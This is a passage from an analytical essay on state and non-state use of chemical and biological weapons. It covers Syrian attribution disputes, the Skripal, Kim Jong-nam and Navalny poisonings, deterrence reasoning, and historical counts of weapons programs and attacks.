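Investigators could often confirm that an attack had taken place, but they needed a mandate to name the attacker. The UN team at Ghouta confirmed the use of sarin but had no authority to say who had fired the rockets. The OPCW fact-finding mission, set up in April 2014 after the first chlorine reports, had the same limit. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State for two attacks with sulfur mustard.

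Russia had voted for the mechanism but turned against it after it blamed Assad. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a sanctions resolution based on the mechanism's chlorine findings. That autumn Russia vetoed three resolutions to extend the mechanism's mandate, which expired at midnight on 17 November 2017. When Douma was attacked less than five months later, neither the OPCW nor any joint body with the UN had the power to name a perpetrator.

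In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto by voting to give this power to the OPCW. Its new Investigation and Identification Team investigated cases that the joint mechanism had not reported on. In 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah in March 2017, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Its later findings covered Saraqib and Douma.

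Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons, as L'Orient Today notes. Russia offered a different explanation for each major attack. It suggested that rebels had fired the rockets at Ghouta, that a Syrian air strike had hit a rebel chemical store at Khan Shaykhun, and that rescuers had staged the scenes at Douma.

The dispute over Douma was harder to dismiss because part of it came from inside the OPCW. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon there. Two months later, an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. He thought the two cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from an aircraft. A second inspector complained that managers had suppressed doubts about whether chlorine had caused the deaths.

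The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020 that Henderson had not been a member of the mission, and that the other inspector had left before it did most of its work. Arias stood by the mission's conclusions. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team, which had also examined whether the attack was staged, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and killed 43 people.

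The leaks revealed a real disagreement among experts, and the OPCW might have persuaded more people by discussing it openly from the start. But anyone who argues that the Douma attack was staged also has to explain why cylinders of almost identical design had turned up at dozens of earlier attack sites, as Schneider and Lütkefend point out. One was Saraqib, which a government helicopter had attacked two months before Douma.

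### What Assad kept

Inspectors had doubted since 2014 that Syria's declaration was complete. By September 2021 their discoveries had forced the government to amend it 17 times, and 20 issues were still unresolved, according to Al-Bab (2021).

In July 2020, after the findings on Latamenah, the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used in those attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its voting rights and some other privileges. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against. Newsday reports that no member state had faced such a penalty before. Syria responded to the suspension by cooperating even less with the OPCW.

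Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government under Ahmad al-Sharaa promised to work with the inspectors. The OPCW executive council's decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" under Assad. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved.

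In May 2026 an OPCW team reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in coastal and central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syrian officials said there were more than 70 munitions, according to The National (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the rockets were of the type that had hit Ghouta. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, adds that the bombs matched those dropped on Latamenah and Khan Shaykhun. Arias said in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* that the discovery confirmed that the former government had "withheld information" and tried to mislead inspectors.

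Syria's new rulers have an interest in incriminating Assad, but OPCW inspectors also took part in the search. The rockets make it harder to believe that rebels carried out the Ghouta attack.

Syrian officials said they had found raw ingredients for sarin as well as bombs. If Assad could still have used sarin after Khan Shaykhun, it is more likely that he stopped because the 2017 strike made him fear another. But the condition of the ingredients is unclear, and Syria's amended declaration lists empty munitions, so he may have had less usable sarin than the number of bombs suggests.

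The amended declaration also added one production facility, two storage facilities and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In November 2025 the OPCW's members had let its executive council decide when to restore Syria's rights (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances," DW reported. Sixty-seven countries sponsored the decision, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*.

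In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council on 3 September (L'Orient Today). The bombs were the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. In early November a team found what it believes is more production or weapons equipment (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Later that month Syria destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

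The search is far from over. When the May report came out, 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised since 2014 were still open, and Syria was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. France told the Security Council that the world was only beginning to learn the extent of the hidden program, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

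Inspection worked well for the weapons Assad agreed to give up. The declared stockpile was far larger than anything found since, so the inspectors probably removed most of his arsenal. They could not make him reveal the rest, and destroying the declared chemicals did not stop him from filling new bombs with commercial chlorine. The inspectors knew for more than a decade that the declaration was incomplete, but they got wide access to undeclared sites only after he lost power.

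### Arrests and warrants

Syria has arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons program, Al-Bab reported in May 2026, and Russia mocked the renewed investigation. The authorities have not named the suspects. A Syrian official told The National that several had been major generals under Assad and that at least four were already on European, British or US sanctions lists. The OPCW passes evidence to a UN body that helps prosecutors build cases over crimes in the war.

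Assad fled to Russia. In November 2023, while he was still in power, French judges had issued a warrant for his arrest over the 2013 attacks. France's highest court canceled it in July 2025 because a serving head of state has immunity from foreign courts. Assad's immunity had ended when he lost office, so the judges soon issued a new warrant. It will have little effect as long as Russia shelters him.

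## What do the Novichok and VX assassinations show?

Western governments accuse Russia and North Korea of using chemical weapons to kill their own opponents. The targets were individuals far from any battlefield, so the attacks are a good test of whether the taboo and the fear of exposure can prevent even small-scale use. It is much less clear what they show about a government's willingness to kill hundreds of people with chemical weapons.

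### Kim Jong-nam

Two women put a liquid on Kim Jong-nam's face as he walked through Kuala Lumpur's international airport on 13 February 2017. He was the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. Security cameras recorded the attack, and Kim Jong-nam died soon afterward, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions N. Korea over Poisoning Death of Estranged Brother* (2018). Malaysian authorities found that VX had killed him, DW reported.

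The women said they thought they were performing a prank for a television show, and Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charges against both in 2019. Police also named several North Korean suspects, but four of them had left the country on the day of the killing, and no court has tried them. North Korea denied involvement, rejected the finding of VX and suggested that Kim had died of a heart attack.

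In March 2018 the US State Department announced that the North Korean government had used VX to kill Kim Jong-nam. It gave no public justification, according to PBS's *State Department determines North Korea used chemical weapons* (2018), so outsiders have to judge the case mainly on what Malaysia disclosed. VX is very hard to produce without a state's resources, North Korean suspects fled at once, and the victim was a possible rival to his half-brother, Kim Jong-un. North Korea was therefore very likely responsible, although nobody has publicly traced the order to Kim Jong-un. North Korea has never joined the CWC, so it did not break that treaty by keeping VX.

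### The Skripals

Sergei Skripal was a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, whom a Russian court had convicted of treason. Russia pardoned him and released him to Britain in a 2010 prisoner exchange, and he settled in the English city of Salisbury under his own name. On 4 March 2018 he and his visiting daughter, Yulia, collapsed on a bench in the city center. Both survived after long hospital treatment.

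The fullest account comes from a public inquiry led by Anthony Hughes, a former UK Supreme Court judge. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) found that two GRU officers using the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov put a Novichok agent on Skripal's front door handle, with support from a third officer. Hughes was "sure" of this, a word he used only for findings proved beyond reasonable doubt.

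Much of the evidence concerns timing. A friend who used Skripal's door handle on Saturday evening stayed well, and investigators found no trace of the agent on things Skripal had touched that night, such as his television remote control. The handle was the most heavily contaminated place they tested. Around midday on Sunday, Petrov and Boshirov were near the house and out of view of street cameras for 16 minutes. They went to the same residential area three times that weekend, each time heading away from the city center. Investigators also found traces of the agent in the men's London hotel room. The men had left it on Sunday morning and never returned, so they must have had the agent before the Skripals fell ill.

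OPCW laboratories confirmed the agent's identity and its high purity. *Syria and Salisbury*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, explains that such high purity points to a well-funded state producer rather than terrorists, because an impure nerve agent kills almost as well. Purity alone doesn't identify Russia, since the CWC lets governments keep small amounts of such agents for defensive research. To link the agent to Russia, Hughes relied partly on former Soviet scientists who had revealed the Novichok program, and on British intelligence that Russia was still making and storing small quantities in the 2000s.

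Russia denies responsibility for the attack and denies that the Soviet program existed. In September 2018 Petrov and Boshirov told the Russian channel RT that they were businessmen who had come to see the sights, and that bad weather had cut short both visits. Russian officials suggested that Britain had staged the poisoning to discredit Russia.

Hughes examined their objections one by one and accepted some, including a complaint that Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, had misrepresented Vladimir Putin's remarks about traitors. But to stage the attack, British officials would have had to improvise it within hours of learning that the two men were going to Salisbury. The men would also have had to wander repeatedly into Skripal's neighborhood by chance.

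The evidence that the GRU carried out the attack is very strong. Hughes also concluded that Putin must have approved it, but this conclusion depends more on inference. Access to Novichok is tightly restricted in Russia, Skripal had a presidential pardon, and a senior British diplomat testified that Russian officials would not risk such an international crisis without approval from above. Hughes heard secret evidence that outsiders cannot check, and Russia took no part in the inquiry.

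### Dawn Sturgess and the claim of control

Petrov and Boshirov flew back to Moscow that night, leaving behind a counterfeit perfume bottle that still contained nearly pure Novichok. On 30 June Charlie Rowley gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, at his flat in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury. She put some on her wrists, quickly fell ill and died on 8 July. Rowley survived with lasting ill effects. Neither had any connection to Skripal.

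OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirms that this was the same chemical as in Salisbury, but the OPCW's laboratories could not determine whether the samples came from the same batch. British scientists, who had longer to run their tests, judged it highly likely that they did. Nobody knows where Rowley, whose memory was poor, found the bottle. Hughes thought Rowley had probably picked it up within days of the attack and kept it unopened for months.

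If the Russian government meant to kill only Skripal, its method made this very hard to guarantee. Yulia was staying in the house, and any visitor might have touched the handle first. Nick Bailey, a detective who searched the house in protective clothing, spent about 16 days in intensive care. A constable who stayed outside fell ill after taking back a torch and camera he had lent the search team.

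The abandoned bottle is even harder to reconcile with control. Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes* reports that Hughes called leaving it behind astonishingly reckless, because even a small quantity could "kill many thousands of innocent people." That number reflects the agent's toxicity rather than the likely death toll, since an abandoned bottle mainly endangers the people who handle it. But the attackers did nothing to keep the toll low. Hughes could not establish whether they had no plan for the leftover agent or had one and had to abandon it.

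The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk was unintentional, whereas Sturgess died because the GRU decided to carry a nerve agent into a city. Her death was an accident only in that nobody had chosen her as a target. A government can lose control of such a weapon even when it selects its victim carefully.

### Alexei Navalny

On 20 August 2020 Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, fell into a coma on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. The plane landed in Omsk, and his family and supporters had him moved to a hospital in Berlin. In September the German government announced that tests had found unequivocal evidence of a Novichok agent. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that his samples contained a chemical that blocks the same enzyme as nerve agents do. The chemical was not one of the Novichoks that CWC members had recently added to the treaty's control lists, so it may have been a new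 variant.

Russian officials said that doctors in Omsk had found no poison, and complained that other governments had not given them access to the samples. In December 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used phone and travel records to identify officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had followed Navalny on his trips. Two UN human rights experts concluded in June 2021 that Russia was responsible.

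The evidence that Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent is strong, and the Russian state is by far the most likely culprit. But no court has tested the evidence about who did it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled only that Russia had failed to investigate properly, and Hughes summarized the case without making his own finding.

Navalny returned to Russia in 2021 and went to prison. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024, of natural causes according to the authorities. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes the presence of the toxin as conclusively confirmed, but poisoning only as "highly likely" to be the cause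 of death. The five governments blamed Russia because the toxin does not occur there naturally and holding Navalny in custody gave the state the means and the opportunity to poison him.

It is reasonable to infer that the Russian state poisoned Navalny, since few others could have poisoned a prisoner in the Arctic. The samples are weaker evidence because someone smuggled them out of Russia, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust the people who collected and carried them, whereas in Britain OPCW staff had collected samples themselves. Moscow called the finding "a Western propaganda hoax," according to Reuters' *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026). The five governments reported Russia to the OPCW (Michigan Public, 2026).

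### What the attacks cost

The Salisbury attack drew the largest response. Twenty-eight countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025). British prosecutors charged the three GRU officers, but Russia refuses to extradite them.

The United States punished both governments under a 1991 law that requires sanctions on any country it finds to have used chemical weapons. It ended arms sales to North Korea and all aid except food and urgent humanitarian help, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2018). North Korea was already so heavily sanctioned that it had little more to lose. In August 2018, the United States found that Russia had used Novichok against the Skripals and then imposed new sanctions on it under the same law, Baker McKenzie reported.

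In November 2019 the CWC's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. These were the first additions in the treaty's history, and Russia accepted them. Using a Novichok to kill someone was already illegal, but listing the agents brought them under the treaty's rules on declarations and inspections.

These penalties did not stop Russia from poisoning people. Navalny fell into his coma less than three months after the new listings took effect in June 2020, and if the five governments are right, Russia poisoned him again in 2024. By then Western countries had imposed much heavier sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, so they had less left to threaten Russia with.

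The response to Salisbury may still have affected where and how Russia attacked. Hughes knew of no later Novichok poisoning in Britain, and Navalny was in Russia both times, where foreign governments had less reason to see an attack as aimed at them. The reported switch to an obscure frog toxin would also make sense if Russian officials wanted a poison that laboratories were less likely to look for. But three attacks are weak evidence for this. Navalny was a major political opponent who happened to live in Russia, and different agencies may have had different poisons.

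North Korea's record since 2017 is even less informative. No government has publicly blamed it for another nerve-agent killing, but Kim Jong-un may not have had another target he wanted dead as much.

Britain imposed further penalties much later. It sanctioned the entire GRU in December 2025, after Hughes published his findings, according to DW. In July 2026 it sanctioned two Russian researchers whom it linked to the frog toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Sanctions imposed years after a killing can punish the people involved, but a government planning another killing may give them little weight.

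### Selective killers or reckless ones?

On one reading, these cases provide very little evidence about mass killing. Each attack was aimed at a particular person whom the government saw as a traitor or a rival. The known Novichok stocks were small. Russia's declared arsenal of nearly 40,000 tons of chemical weapons would have been far more useful for killing large numbers of people, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed it. The attackers also used false names or unwitting helpers, and their governments denied responsibility, which suggests that they wanted to limit the consequences.

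Hughes's findings cast doubt on the last part of this argument. He thought the GRU officers must have known that tests would almost certainly reveal a nerve agent. If Russia had only wanted revenge, he reasoned, trained officers could have arranged something that looked like an accident. He concluded that the attack was most likely a public demonstration of power, and that Russia was willing to accept the blame. The State Department likewise called the airport killing a "public display of contempt" for the norm against chemical weapons.

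Some evidence counts against Hughes's interpretation. Doctors in Salisbury first suspected an opioid overdose, and test results did not strongly suggest a nerve agent until early on Tuesday, more than a day after Petrov and Boshirov had left Britain. The planners may have hoped that no one would identify the cause. Or they may have wanted to send other defectors a message while still denying responsibility, since even a denial that few people believe can give friendly governments an excuse not to act.

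The darker reading starts with Russia's failure to declare Novichok after it joined the CWC in 1997. Hughes was sure that Russia still had some in 2018. The Soviet Union had similarly hidden its biological weapons from the BWC's other members. While inspectors verified the destruction of Russia's huge declared arsenal, Russia kept a small secret one, and it later used some of it in a foreign city. The people who approved the attack either didn't think much about bystanders or didn't care. They evidently judged the likely penalties bearable, and the attack on Navalny in 2020 suggests that the actual penalties did not change their minds.

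This second reading is right about the treaty and about bystanders. No government that took the CWC seriously would have kept the Novichok, and the taboo did not stop anyone involved from using it. But while the assassinations are strong evidence that the governments behind them would accept a risk of strangers dying, they are hardly any evidence that those governments would set out to kill hundreds of them. Even the argument about broken promises does not apply to North Korea, which never joined the treaty.

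### Why small attacks can survive deterrence

A government can be deterred from massacres and still carry out assassinations, because the expected punishment for an assassination is much lighter. The deterrence formula can illustrate this with invented numbers, in a case where a government gains nothing by holding back (*V* = 0) and any attack has an even chance of success.

- **Assassination:** Success is worth 10 and the response to exposure costs 3. Even if exposure is certain, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so the attack goes ahead.
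- **Mass killing:** Success is worth 50, but exposure could lead to war and costs 500. The expected value is 25 − 500*q*, which is negative whenever the chance of exposure and punishment is above 5 percent.

So the same government, with the same lack of scruples, would murder an exile openly but avoid a massacre, even one for which it had a good chance of escaping blame. Cold War strategists described a similar effect of nuclear weapons, the stability–instability paradox, in which enemies who dare not risk a major war may feel freer to harm each other in smaller ways.

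If a government believed it could pass off a mass killing as an accident or a natural outbreak, and put the chance of exposure below 5 percent, the threat would no longer be enough to restrain it. Its leaders might still refuse because they thought mass murder was wrong. The assassinations don't show whether leaders would refuse, but they do show that moral objections to poison are not enough to stop a government from using it on an individual enemy.

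There is no good evidence that assassinating individuals with chemical weapons leads governments to use them against crowds. Russian troops have used chemical agents in Ukraine, but nothing suggests that this resulted from the assassinations. But two governments over less than a decade are too small a sample to rule out a connection, and repeated use could gradually make chemical weapons seem more acceptable to other governments. The mass expulsions of Russian diplomats in 2018 are evidence that this had not happened by then.

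The closest example of escalation is Syria, where the massacre at Ghouta followed months of smaller, unpunished gas attacks. Those attacks were part of a war, so they don't show a government moving from assassination to massacre. They do suggest that a government may try a larger attack if smaller ones go unpunished. Russia had less reason to expect impunity after the Salisbury poisoning, because more than two dozen governments responded within weeks.

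## How often have states used these weapons, compared with non-state groups?

The Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria, Russia and North Korea are well known because something went wrong in each case, so they can't show how governments usually behave. A fair estimate also has to include governments that had such weapons and never used them, though secrecy makes those governments hard to count.

### Biological programs

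Only about two dozen countries have organized biological weapons programs since 1900, according to a recent estimate by Glenn Cross, a former US intelligence officer for biological weapons, and Seth Carus, who has spent years cataloguing these programs (*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, 2025). Seven countries ran one between the world wars, and the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s.

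Most of these programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. As far as anyone knows, only the Soviet Union and the United States developed the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale, and neither used it in war.

Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, in attacks on China during the Second World War. An army organization best known by the name of its main unit, Unit 731, and led by the physician Shiro Ishii, spread plague and other diseases in Chinese cities and villages and killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Estimates of deaths from the attacks range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, partly because Japan destroyed records and partly because epidemics were common in wartime China anyway. In 1942, Japanese troops reportedly fell ill in large numbers after entering areas their own side had contaminated.

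Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, and China had no comparable weapons to retaliate with. After the war, the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their data.

The figure of two dozen is uncertain and rests partly on unpublished research. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, says only that at least 12 countries have had programs. Suspicion is also unreliable evidence of a program. Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, checked the sources behind experts' lists of known and suspected programs and concluded that 18 countries had never had one.

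### Chemical programs and their users since 1945

Under the CWC, eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles and 14 declared former production plants. Some countries declared both, Bosnia and Serbia each inherited plants from Yugoslavia, and the plant Japan declared belonged to a religious cult. Adjusting for this gives an initial list of 13 governments that had stockpiles or production plants: Albania, Britain, China, France, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Syria, the United States and Yugoslavia.

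Egypt, North Korea, Rhodesia and South Africa also belong on the list, and probably Israel, which has never confirmed having a program. That makes about 18. A few more countries may have had small programs that never became public.

Most of the 18 states never used their weapons after 1945, and many gave them up. China, for example, declared in 1997 that it had dismantled a small offensive program, and the OPCW has since carried out more than 500 inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* notes that by 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile.

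Three governments used lethal gas on a large scale: Egypt, Iraq and Syria. Egypt dropped mustard and phosgene on royalist villages while intervening in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, though it denied using gas. The gas probably killed more than a thousand people, including about 200 in a reported raid on the village of Kitaf in January 1967.

Other states used these weapons covertly. In the late 1970s, Rhodesia's white-minority government poisoned clothing and food intended for nationalist guerrillas, killing hundreds of people. South Africa's apartheid-era program, Project Coast, supplied poisons for attacks on individual opponents, though a court acquitted its head, Wouter Basson, of all charges in 2002. Cross and Carus write that both governments also used biological agents against guerrillas.

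### Ukraine and Sudan

Russia's war in Ukraine has produced far more reported incidents than any other recent conflict. In March 2026, the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW reported more than 12,500 since the full-scale invasion began (*Statement by the delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*, 2026). By November, Ukraine was reporting 14,000 (Fenbert, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, 2026). Russian troops typically use drones to drop gas grenades into shelters, forcing soldiers into the open, where conventional weapons can kill them.

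The evidence is strongest for CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the CWC bans as a method of warfare. The Kyiv Independent's *OPCW both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated* reported that the OPCW at first said neither Russia nor Ukraine had given enough evidence for its accusations. The OPCW then sent three technical missions at Ukraine's request, and its laboratories found CS in battlefield samples each time. It did not say who had used the gas, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons watchdog says found banned CS agent in Ukraine-supplied samples* (2025).

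The more serious charge is that Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The United States concluded in 2024 that it had, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Dutch and German intelligence agencies later described Russian use of banned chemicals, including chloropicrin, as "standardized and routine," according to T4P's *How Russia Uses Chemical Agents Against Ukrainian Military Personnel*. The OPCW's published laboratory findings don't settle whether the charge is true, so outsiders have to rely mainly on Western intelligence.

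Russia denies all of it and says it no longer has a military chemical arsenal, and its mission to the OPCW said the organization's reports on Ukraine had "no real basis," the Russian state news agency TASS reported. In November 2026, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, told RIA Novosti, another state agency, that Russia regularly gives the OPCW data on Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. Ukraine denies using them.

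That month, Ukraine circulated a 79-page report blaming Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024. The OPCW said Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, and more than 30 countries and the European Union demanded that Russia stop. Tarabrin replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

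Russia has very probably used CS many times, and probably chloropicrin as well. The total of 14,000 is much less certain because it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. In an earlier statement, the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW said that most of the recorded cases involved munitions of unspecified type and that more than 2,862 soldiers had sought medical care. Ukraine attributes at least three deaths to chemical exposure, according to *Russia still using chemical weapons in battle, experts say*. That figure excludes soldiers whom the gas drove into gunfire.

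If tear gas counts as a chemical weapon, the United States has also used chemical weapons, because its forces used large amounts of CS in Vietnam. The US government maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas, and the CWC's explicit ban came later.

Much less is public about Sudan. In May 2025 the United States said that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. American officials had told reporters that the army used chlorine. Sudan called the charge baseless and set up a committee to investigate. The United States did not publish its evidence, so it would be a mistake to count this allegation alongside Syria's use.

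### Whom the United States suspects now

The US government publishes an assessment of other countries' compliance with the BWC. The most recent edition appears to be the one from April 2025, which covers 2024. In it, the U.S. State Department (2025) says that two countries have offensive biological weapons programs and raises concerns about two more:

| Country | US assessment |
|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive program that "absorbed, not dismantled," the Soviet one |
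| North Korea | Has a national offensive program and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research; could turn legitimate research to weapons if its leaders ordered it |
| China | Does military research on toxins that raises concerns; has not shown that it eliminated a program dating from the 1950s |

The report defines a program as an effort, approved by a country's leadership, to acquire or keep biological agents for use or potential use as weapons. It says that China is probably able to use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, but it does not say that China or Iran has a program today.

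Russia describes its military biological work as defensive. China's foreign ministry says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has always supported a complete ban. Iran has told other BWC members that it has no biodefense program, only some defensive studies. North Korea last filed a report under the convention's information exchange in 1990, when it said it had nothing to declare.

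The American list has changed. According to the Arms Control Association, the edition covering 2002 and 2003 named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria as having or seeking biological weapons. The US view of North Korea has also shifted without any obvious change in the country. According to the Stimson Center, a research organization in Washington, the State Department first accused North Korea of having a mature offensive program, then mentioned only its research infrastructure for nearly a decade, and then returned to the original accusation.

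Cross and Carus conclude that the number of countries pursuing biological weapons is at an all-time low. This is probably true of large military programs, because satellites and spies can detect the production plants, trained units and exercises that such programs need. But Cross and Carus also say that intelligence agencies largely cannot detect small covert programs, so the low count may partly reflect how well governments hide them.

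Past estimates of states' biological weapons programs have been both too high and too low. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons work and knew almost nothing about the extent of Japan's. American intelligence later badly underestimated the Soviet program.

In 2022, the United States said that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to meet their commitments under the Chemical Weapons Convention (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). Syria's government has since fallen, and its successor is cooperating with inspectors.

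### From counts to percentages

One large-scale user among about 24 biological programs is 1/24, or roughly 4 percent. It is tempting to treat this as the chance that a government with such a program will use it for mass killing. But the figure changes a great deal with small changes in what we count:

| What counts as a case | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale biological use, about 24 programs | 1 of 24 | 4% |
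| The same, with the lower count of 12 programs | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| The same, if one other large attack passed for a natural outbreak | 2 of 24 | 8% |
| The same, if six more programs stayed secret and unused | 1 of 30 | 3% |
| Biological use of any size in a conflict, adding Germany, Rhodesia and South Africa | At least 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Large-scale use of lethal gas since 1945 | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| Any chemical attack meant to kill since 1945, including assassinations | At least 8 of 18 | 44% |

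The count of biological use of any size includes Germany because its agents infected livestock bound for the Allies with anthrax and glanders, a disease of horses, during the First World War. The eight governments in the last row are Egypt, Iraq, Syria, Rhodesia, South Africa, Russia, North Korea and Israel. Israel is included because its agents poisoned the Hamas leader Khaled Mashal in Jordan in 1997, though it then had to supply the antidote. If Russia's use of a choking agent in Ukraine counts as large-scale use of lethal gas, Russia joins Egypt, Iraq and Syria in that category, and the category's share rises from 17 to 22 percent.

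The result also depends on the starting date. The chemical rows begin in 1945, so they leave out the First World War, when most of the major armies used gas, and the 1930s, when Italy and Japan used it. A count from 1914 would make governments look much less restrained. The Geneva Protocol dates only from 1925, which is a reason to start later than 1914, but doing so would leave out some of the worst years.

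Counting programs also gives a brief project the same weight as one that lasted sixty years. Counting program-years, one for each year a program ran, avoids this. Nobody has reliable dates for all 24 programs, but if they lasted 15 years on average, the total is 24 × 15 = 360 program-years. One government began large-scale attacks during that time, so the rate is 1/360, or about 0.3 percent per program per year.

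That sounds much safer than 4 percent, but it adds up. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of at least one such decision over *n* years would be

*1 − (1 − 1/360)ⁿ*.

This comes to about 4 percent for a 15-year program and 15 percent for a 60-year one. But the risk is surely not constant. Japan attacked in the middle of a long war, and a country at peace has far fewer occasions to use its weapons.

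With so few cases, chance alone could account for most of these differences. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 21 percent for one case in 24, and from about 4 to 41 percent for three in 18. These ranges overlap so much that the counts don't even establish that chemical programs are more likely than biological ones to end in large-scale use.

Even these wide ranges wrongly assume that the programs were similar and independent of one another. Some governments started programs because they feared a rival's, and most never had an effective weapon, so their failure to attack is weak evidence of restraint. By Cross and Carus's standard, only two countries could spread biological agents on a large scale, and neither used them. Japan, which did attack, isn't one of the two. The 4 percent figure therefore combines the one government that used biological weapons heavily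 with many that had little they could use.

If some attacks went undetected, the true rates are higher than the recorded ones. Cross and Carus write that covert biological attacks on internal enemies usually go unnoticed, and that most of those now public were disclosed only years later. This is a serious problem for counts of assassinations and small attacks on guerrillas, but less so for counts of mass killings with gas, which leave too many witnesses to stay hidden for long. A large biological attack that looked like a natural epidemic might be easier to conceal, but there is no good evidence that one has happened since 1945.

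### Attacks by non-state groups

Non-state groups have killed far fewer people with these weapons. The best-known cases are these:

| Attacker | Weapon and date | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin, Matsumoto, 1994 | 1 | 8 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin, Tokyo subway, 1995 | 1 | 14 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Biological agents, 1990–1995 | About 10 attempts | 0 |
| Probably one scientist | Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 2 mailings | 5 |
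| Islamic State | Chlorine and mustard, Iraq and Syria, 2014–2016 | At least 52 | Few confirmed |

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant, which Japan later declared under the CWC. It tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died. It then turned to sarin. The subway attack injured thousands of people but killed far fewer than the cult had hoped, because the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude.

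The anthrax letters infected 22 people. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel found in 2011 that the genetic evidence did not prove the case by itself. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack by a non-state actor in recent decades was carried out by someone with government training, equipment and anthrax.

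Among non-state groups, the Islamic State came closest to using chemical weapons as a government might. It held territory, including Mosul and its university laboratories, and made its own sulfur mustard. The research company IHS counted at least 52 chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and November 2016, most of which killed nobody.

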